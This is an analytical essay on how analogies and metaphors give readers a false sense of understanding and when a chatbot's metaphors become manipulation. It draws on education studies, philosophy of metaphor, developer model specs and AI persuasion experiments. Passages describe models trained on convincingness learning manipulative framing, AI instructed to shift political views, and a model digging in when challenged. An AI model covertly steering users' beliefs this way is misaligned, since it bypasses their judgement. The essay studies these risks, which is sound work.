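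In *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) found that adding analogies made geology concepts seem much more familiar. This familiarity may be what creates the illusion. If a textbook compares a glacier to honey sliding down a plate, readers who know honey well may feel that they know glaciers, even if they have not worked out what the two have in common.

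Overconfidence can mislead students in two ways. Suppose a student predicts a score of four out of five on tests about glaciers and earthquakes, then scores two on glaciers and four on earthquakes. The predictions are too high on average, and they give the student no reason to reread the chapter on glaciers. Wiley, Griffin and colleagues measured the second problem by correlating each student's predictions with their scores across topics.

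Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, tested AI-written analogies in a Chinese high school. They had GPT-4o write 30 analogies for ten concepts in physics and biology, and judged 16 of them correct. When they added rules to the prompt to prevent the errors they had found, the total was still 16 out of 30.

Students then took a test of 20 questions on four concepts they had not yet studied. Everyone had textbook explanations, and half also had an analogy for each concept. There were 22 valid test papers from each group. Students with analogies did better in biology (p = 0.042), where the textbook explanations were long, but not in physics. They were more confident in both subjects. Within each group, students' confidence about a concept was almost unrelated to how many questions they answered correctly.

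*Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) identifies incorrect mappings and oversimplification as ways a poor analogy can create or reinforce a misconception. The test in the Chinese school included an example of each. The researchers deliberately included an analogy for nuclear fission and fusion that they had judged to be wrong. Some students noticed the error, and the group with analogies did no better on any of the five questions on that topic.

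According to the textbook, cells such as B cells recognise antigens, the substances that trigger an immune response, and plasma cells release antibodies to eliminate them. The analogy for the immune response was correct but covered only the plasma cells. On one question, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower among students who had the analogy, and their wrong answers suggested that some thought plasma cells did the recognising. With 22 students per group, the difference is about six people on one question out of twenty, which could be chance. But the mistake matches what the analogy left out, and two of the four students interviewed from that group said they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

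Newer models probably make fewer outright errors than GPT-4o. Omissions are harder to eliminate, because every analogy leaves something out.

Analogies worked better when teachers controlled them. In a second study, two teachers chose and edited GPT-4o's analogies for use in one class and taught another class without them, over 12 lessons in total. Shao and colleagues report good feedback and better homework in the class with analogies. The physics teacher advised comparing only part of a concept. For example, falling dominoes illustrate a nuclear chain reaction well, but the conversion of mass into energy has no everyday counterpart, and inventing one leads to mistakes. The researchers conclude that AI-written analogies are not yet suitable for students working alone.

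Students' opinions are not enough to settle whether analogies help, because analogies seem to inflate the feeling of understanding. In *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (2025), students compared AI's analogies with their own and reported that the activity was useful for their understanding, but such reports measure how well students feel they understand.

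### Water in pipes

A common analogy compares an electric circuit to water that a pump pushes round a closed loop of pipe. Most of the mapping works well for a simple circuit.

| Water | Electricity | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | Battery | Yes |
| Difference in pressure | Voltage | Yes |
| Rate of flow | Current | Yes |
| Narrow stretch of pipe | Bulb or other resistance | Yes |
| Cut pipe, with water pouring out | Cut wire | No |

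The analogy shows why two bulbs in a loop carry the same current. A narrow stretch of pipe slows the flow all the way round without using up water, so the same amount passes every point each second. A bulb likewise reduces the current throughout the circuit, though beginners often think the first bulb uses up some of it and leaves less for the second. If a 6-volt battery drives a current through a bulb with a resistance of 3 ohms, the current is 6 / 3 = 2 amperes. With a second identical bulb in the loop, it is 6 / 6 = 1 ampere through both.

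Suppose someone cuts the wire just beyond the first bulb. A reader who imagines a cut pipe will picture water still flowing from the pump, through the narrow stretch and out of the broken end, and will predict that the first bulb stays lit. But it goes out, because the current stops all round the loop. A blocked pipe would have been a better comparison. The mistake can also be dangerous, since the end of a cut mains cable can kill someone even though nothing is pouring out of it.

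A reader who pictures electric current as water in a pipe can't tell from the picture where the comparison fails. Water gushing from a broken pipe is at least as easy to imagine as water squeezing through a narrow one, so the wrong prediction that current pours out of a cut wire feels as well founded as the right prediction about a thin one. A reader who answered four questions about flow and one about the cut wire might expect to get all five right but get only four.

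The household metaphor for public debt can mislead in the same way, because a reader can picture the family's credit limit as easily as the interest it pays.

### What a well-calibrated reader would do

A well-calibrated reader's confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80 per cent of the claims they are 80 per cent sure of are true. They would not trust a claim more just because its explanation was vivid, since a model can write a vivid explanation of something false. They would still pay attention to analogies, because the biology students learned something from theirs.

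Readers could test an analogy by using it to predict something it was not written to explain, then looking up the answer. For the water analogy, a good test is to predict what happens when a wire is cut. Readers could also predict their score on a few questions before answering them. Comparing the predicted score with the actual one would show whether they understood the subject or only felt that they did.

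They would also argue back, even if they expected the chatbot never to change its position, because the purpose is to test their own view. But the chatbot's reply should not decide the matter. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's suggestions, and the model defended its original answer more strongly the more they pushed. MIT Sloan recommends checking a model's output outside the chat.

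The credit card metaphor implies that lenders will soon refuse to lend the government more. If that were true, lenders would probably already be demanding higher interest. The interest rates on government bonds are public, so the reader can check them without deciding how far to trust the chatbot.

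## When influence by metaphor becomes manipulation

To check the credit card metaphor against bond interest rates, a reader first has to work out that it implies a limit on borrowing. If the writer had stated that limit plainly, the reader could have accepted or rejected it directly. Whether a metaphor can manipulate people depends partly on whether it makes a claim they can reject, and philosophers disagree about whether metaphors make such claims.

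### What a metaphor asserts

In *Metaphor* (1955), the philosopher Max Black discusses the sentence "man is a wolf". Readers apply common beliefs about wolves, such as that they are fierce and hungry, to human beings, and so notice some human traits and overlook others. A literal paraphrase could list these traits, but it would give them all equal weight, and readers would lose the metaphor's sense of which ones matter most. Black calls this "a loss in cognitive content", because he thinks a metaphor conveys something that no literal sentence can fully replace.

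In *What Metaphors Mean* (1978), Donald Davidson rejected the idea that a metaphor has a second meaning for readers to decode. He argued that "man is a wolf" has only its literal meaning, which is false. The metaphor makes people notice things, as a joke or a picture does, and there is no fixed list of what they will notice. On this account, someone who hears government borrowing described as the nation's credit card and decides that the government must spend less has reached that conclusion alone, because nobody asserted it.

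Elisabeth Camp's *Why Metaphors Make Good Insults* (2017) combines parts of both views. Camp thinks a metaphor offers a perspective, a way of thinking about something that highlights some of its features and connects them. But she also thinks speakers use metaphors to make claims. If someone calls a manager a bulldozer, "No, she listens to everyone" is a sensible reply, and the speaker can't dismiss it by pointing out that nobody took the word literally.

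The table shows what each account implies for a metaphor such as the maxed-out credit card.

| | Can it be false? | Can it be unfair? | Can the writer deny it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | It can misinform, though no literal sentence captures exactly how | Yes, by giving the wrong features prominence | In part, because every paraphrase is open to dispute |
| Davidson | Yes, but only in the literal sense, which nobody cares about | Yes, in what it leads people to notice | Easily, because the writer never asserted it |
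| Camp | Yes, when the writer uses it to make a claim | Yes, even if the claim is true | The details, but not the main claim |

Camp's account best fits how people argue about politics. The economists who wrote to the BBC treated "maxed out" as a false claim about borrowing, and their letter made sense to readers. A follower of Davidson could reply that the economists were correcting what audiences would conclude, rather than what the editor had said. But that reply would let any speaker disown any metaphor, which is hard to accept when the speaker could easily predict what audiences would conclude.

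Rejecting the claim may not remove the metaphor's influence. Richard Moran's *Seeing and Believing* (1989) separates what a speaker claims through a metaphor from the force of the image, which can stay in a listener's mind even if they deny the claim. Camp makes a similar point about insults, since anyone who understands one has already had to think of its victim in the way it suggests. The economists faced this problem too, because they had to repeat the credit card metaphor to object to it.

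Rachel Fraser's *The Ethics of Metaphor* (2018) concerns a different kind of complaint, which is mainly about the source domain. Jewish groups have condemned casual Holocaust imagery, mental health organisations have objected to psychosis metaphors, and feminists have objected to rape metaphors. A politician who calls corruption a cancer may describe corruption fairly and still hurt people who have cancer. That can be a good reason to choose another word, but the metaphor isn't manipulative, because it hasn't made anyone's judgement about corruption worse.

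### The argument that an unannounced metaphor manipulates

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. This distinction is clear but rather narrow, because a countdown timer on a shopping website can rush a customer into buying even if the deadline is real. A broader definition treats manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's judgement rather than informing it, whether or not it deceives them.

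On the broader definition, someone could argue that a chatbot manipulates its users whenever it uses a metaphor to discuss a contested question without telling them. The argument has three premises.

1. The metaphor replaces a neutral presentation with one that favours a side.
2. It does this covertly, so readers can't inspect what it implies as they could inspect a literal claim.
3. Influence that readers can't inspect gets round their judgement.

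The first premise assumes that a neutral presentation was available, but no wording is neutral. An answer about public debt that starts with the size of the debt gives a different impression from one that starts with the railways it paid for. In the crime experiments, even the plain word "problem" affected how severe crime seemed. The premise does hold in a weaker form, because a metaphor can favour one side more than another available wording would. For example, "the government has maxed out its credit card" leaves less for the reader to decide than "the government borrowed more this year than last".

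Literal wording can frame an issue just as quietly, which is a problem for the second premise. "How quickly should the government reduce its borrowing?" contains no striking metaphor, but it assumes that borrowing should fall. A reader could easily miss that assumption, whereas most people in the crime experiments could recall the metaphor shortly afterwards. Unlike the question about borrowing, which contains a single assumption, the credit card metaphor suggests several at once: that a limit exists, that the government is close to it, and that someone has been careless. Readers can list these too, though it takes more effort.

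The third premise is the weakest, because metaphors can reveal reasons. The farmer's loan prompts readers to ask what the borrowed money will earn, which is a good question. People who read that crime is a virus and then think about prevention are also using their judgement. People accept a lot of influence they never inspect, such as a doctor's choice of which risks to mention, and are often better informed for it.

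The argument therefore fails as a claim about every unannounced metaphor. It is more plausible as the narrower claim that a metaphor manipulates when it influences readers by implying something they would reject, or give less weight, if they saw it stated next to the relevant evidence.

This suggests testing whether a metaphor still moves readers when its implication is written out beside the evidence. Researchers could run this test as an experiment. In an example with invented numbers, an answer with the credit card metaphor raises support for spending cuts by 4 points compared with the same answer in plain words. When the answer also states the borrowing limit that the metaphor implies and gives current interest rates, the increase is only 1 point. Three of the 4 points then depended on readers not examining the claim. If the increase had stayed at 4 points, the metaphor would have influenced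 readers in much the same way as a stated reason.

### Four cases

Suppose a user asks whether the government should borrow more to build railways, and a chatbot answers that the country has already maxed out its credit card. The metaphor fails the test if investors are lending to the government at low interest rates and the answer doesn't mention it. The same sentence could pass in a country where investors have stopped buying new government bonds, because the evidence would support what it implies. A chatbot that compares governments to households just to explain that both pay interest has pointed out a true similarity. Whether the household metaphor is manipulative therefore depends on what a particular answer implies and on the facts at the time.

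Describing illness as war is a harder case because its effect depends so much on the reader. Susan Sontag's *Illness as Metaphor* (1978) attacked military language about cancer and argued that the metaphors attached to the disease add to patients' stigma. Elena Semino and colleagues at Lancaster University later studied how people with cancer write about it online. Some felt like failures when they thought of themselves as losing a fight, while others drew strength and pride from fighting. Journey metaphors could also help or discourage people.

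Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to have another round of chemotherapy, and it tells them to keep fighting. The metaphor makes stopping treatment look like surrender. The decision should depend on how likely the treatment is to help and what its side effects would be, and if the answer leaves these out, the metaphor sways the patient in their place. If the patient already calls the illness a fight, a chatbot could use the word and give the odds as well. That wouldn't be manipulation, although the same answer might distress a different patient.

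The description of migrants as a flood exposes a weakness in the test. It implies that many people are arriving, that they will do damage, and that a barrier would stop them. These claims are easy to restate, and readers can look for evidence on each. But water has no reasons for moving, and nobody can treat it unjustly, so a reader who thinks of migrants as water may never ask what happens to the people on the other side of the barrier. The metaphor leaves those people out without making a false claim about them, and a restatement will miss the omission unless the writer also lists what the comparison hides. Moran's point also applies, since a reader may reject every claim and still picture a flood. A chatbot that has the figures can write that arrivals rose by 40 per cent, which is more informative and less slanted.

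The last case is a metaphor that the user asked for. Someone who requests a metaphor for public debt knows that a comparison is coming and can ask for another one, so the influence isn't hidden. But they haven't asked for a particular view of government borrowing, and if they don't know the subject, they can't tell that comparing debt to a credit card implies a limit while comparing it to a farmer's loan doesn't. The request therefore makes manipulation less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also counts as consent only for the person who made it. If a campaigner asks for a speech full of flood metaphors, the campaigner is trying to influence voters with the model's help, and those voters haven't agreed to it.

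### Can a model manipulate without intentions?

People usually think of manipulation as intentional. A model that writes "credit card" because the phrase often follows "the nation's" in its training data may intend nothing by it, and it is disputed whether language models have intentions in any ordinary sense. If manipulation requires an intention, perhaps only the people who build and use these models can manipulate anyone.

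Two proposals avoid this conclusion. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking whether a system acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. Researchers can investigate this through the system's behaviour and training without first deciding whether it has a mind. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless, in the sense that they want to influence people but don't care whether their methods reveal reasons to those people. An example is a salesman who would use true reasons or false ones as long as the customer buys.

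Training can produce something similar. OpenAI's reward for a playful style led its models to write about goblins, although nobody had asked for them. Suppose that raters scored answers partly on how convincing they were, and that answers with household metaphors scored higher. The model would learn to use those metaphors because they had convinced raters, and the reward would be the same whether the metaphors had informed the raters or misled them. Under Carroll and colleagues' proposal, this would count as manipulation if the influence were also covert. A household metaphor that the model used only because it is common would not count, even if it misled readers just as badly.

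Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by training two copies of a model, one rewarded for being convincing and the other only for being accurate, and comparing their metaphors. The answer would matter for deciding who is to blame and what to fix. It matters less to the reader, who ends up with the same mistaken belief about government borrowing either way. In both cases, a developer who knowingly leaves the effect in place has also made a choice.

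### What developers say they want

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026 and uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, define manipulation as trying to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They allow Claude to share evidence, give demonstrations and arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. They acknowledge that the line can be hard to draw, and consider it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them, or if the person would be upset to find out.

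Several rules in the constitution's passages on deception, manipulation and political balance apply to metaphor, although the passages don't mention it. Claude must not create false impressions through "deceptive framing" or "selective emphasis", even with statements that are technically true, so calling "maxed out" a figure of speech would not excuse a false impression it created. On political topics, Claude should by default give balanced information and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible, which would count against using "flood".

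Askell and Carlsmith allow some framing. If someone's pet died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier, Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as it doesn't deceive them. Claude may also answer within a framework that is obvious from the context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. Using a metaphor that the user requested is similar, and the constitution generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked. The tarot example is a weak justification for adopting a user's credit card metaphor, though, because many users don't realise that the metaphor is a framework.

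The constitution also gives a reason for caution specific to chatbots. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and Askell and Carlsmith want it to avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views". A metaphor repeated across millions of answers could make readers' views more alike.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version groups the rules under five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*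 (2026) notes that the principle about supporting users' own understanding and decisions is new.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version keeps these red-line principles unchanged. The new version also warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should instead point out considerations that the person may have missed.

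Neither Newsroom America nor *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports any rule about figurative language. How the Spec applies to metaphor depends on whether a metaphor counts as style or as a perspective. OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to follow what people prefer. It has kept a stronger default that the model should approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it might please them. If the credit card metaphor is only a matter of style, a model may use it with anyone who enjoys vivid writing, but if it is a perspective, as Camp would say, the model should wait until someone asks for it.

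Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a metaphor on a contested topic would be a useful difficult case. It would be easy to add, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The audit that found framing in about a third of model replies tested models that predate both documents, so it can't show whether the new rules have changed anything.

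### Naming, restating and competing

A chatbot could limit a metaphor's influence in the same answer that uses it. It could point out the metaphor: "People often compare public debt to a credit card bill, but this is only a comparison." It could say literally what the metaphor implies and check whether it's true: "The comparison implies that the government is close to a borrowing limit. Investors are currently lending to it at 3 per cent, which suggests that it isn't." Or it could offer a competing metaphor, such as the farmer's loan.

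Naming the metaphor is the easiest of these measures and probably the weakest. Most readers already know they are reading a comparison, and naming it doesn't show them where it goes wrong. It also repeats the image. A literal restatement gives readers a claim to check, which the test for manipulation requires. But the model has to identify what the metaphor implies, and some models are better at writing metaphors than at working out their mappings. Restating every figure of speech would also make answers tiresome, so a developer would probably reserve restatements for contested topics and for metaphors central to the argument.

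No published experiment seems to have tested either remedy on metaphors that a chatbot wrote. The closest studies compare a metaphorical text with a literal one, but each reader sees only one version, so these studies can't show what happens when a restatement follows the metaphor.

Research on rival frames is more advanced, though most of it concerns arguments rather than metaphors. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, found that people who saw opposing frames together were more likely to choose the side that matched their own principles. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, found that two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out, while a strong frame beat a weak one. They measured strength by asking other people how convincing each frame was, so a strong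 frame was not necessarily a correct one.

These findings support giving both metaphors, but only if they are about equally good. If a chatbot pairs a vivid credit card metaphor with a dull farm metaphor, the credit card will probably influence readers more. The two should also appear in the same answer, because Chong and Druckman reported in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that when time passed between competing messages, people often gave most weight to the latest one. Two metaphors can also share a fault. Neither a household nor a farm can print money, so a reader who sees both metaphors still won't learn that many governments can.

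Landau, Keefer and Swanson tested whether extending a metaphor can counter its influence in *"Undoing" a Rhetorical Metaphor* (2017), and found some support for the idea. For example, someone told that a state, like a family, must live within its means might reply that a sensible family still borrows to mend a leaking roof. The reply keeps the comparison but changes the conclusion. This may work well in a debate, but a chatbot that did it would keep readers thinking of the state as a household, when it might be better to teach them that it isn't one.

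### Warning the user

The best recent evidence on warnings comes from two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Participants gave their views on a political topic, talked to an AI instructed to change them, and then answered the same questions again. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

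The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and questions about housing, including which of two charities should receive $100. The second used Grok 4.5 and one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. It also included a group that read the same warning and learned which side the AI would argue for. The table shows how many points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, people's views moved in the AI's direction when they had read a warning.

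| Experiment | Warning | Reduction (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (1,992 people) | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Fifteen topics (1,216 people) | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Fifteen topics | General, plus the AI's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Orchinik and Rand pooled the results as percentages and found that warnings reduced the change in views by 48.1 per cent, with a plausible range from 36.8 to 59.5. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. They had registered their main analyses in advance and included every study of such warnings on political persuasion that their team had run, so unpublished failures of their own can't have inflated the result.

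"Roughly one-half" is less certain than that range suggests. Pooled in points, the reduction was 2.06 and the average change without a warning was 8.42, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics and experiments differently, and the 8.42 is very uncertain, with a range from 0.5 to 16.3. It also isn't a clean measure of persuasion, because the AI nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the second time, whoever they have talked to. A warning wouldn't prevent that shift. The experiments are good evidence that a warning helps, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

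Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. A general warning may still not be enough for metaphors, because knowing which side an AI supports is different from knowing how a sentence works. A reader could be on guard against arguments for spending cuts and still not ask whether governments have credit limits.

The conversations also differed from ordinary ones because the AI had instructions to persuade. When someone asks an ordinary question about public debt, the AI usually has no such instructions, and a notice that someone had told it to argue for cuts would then be false. The general warning would still be accurate, since any answer may emphasise one side. Orchinik and Rand compared factual with emotional appeals in the housing experiment but did not vary metaphors.

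| Remedy | Tested on metaphor | Tested on frames or persuasion in general |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the metaphor | Apparently not in AI answers | Only indirectly, through general warnings |
| Literal restatement | Apparently not as an addition to the metaphor | Not in these experiments |
| Rival metaphor | Little direct evidence | Yes, with competing frames |
| Extending the metaphor | Yes, with metaphors written by people | Does not apply |
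| Warning the user | Apparently not | Yes, with AI that had instructions to persuade |

A direct test of warnings about metaphor would need a very large sample. The pooled estimate from experiments on political topics is that metaphorical wording moves readers by 0.04 standard deviations. If that estimate holds, a warning that halved the effect would change it by only 0.02. Researchers would need about 78,400 people in each of four groups (metaphorical or literal wording, with or without a warning) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change. It would be better to start with a metaphor that has already shown a larger effect.

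Tests of warnings should also include some metaphors that lead readers to a true conclusion. A warning that made people ignore the credit card and farmer's loan metaphors equally would protect them from a false belief about borrowing limits, but it would also discourage them from asking what the borrowed money will earn. Orchinik and Rand raise the same concern about accurate AI in general, and want future warnings to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything. A literal restatement has an advantage over a warning because it gives readers the evidence they need to accept one metaphor and reject the other.
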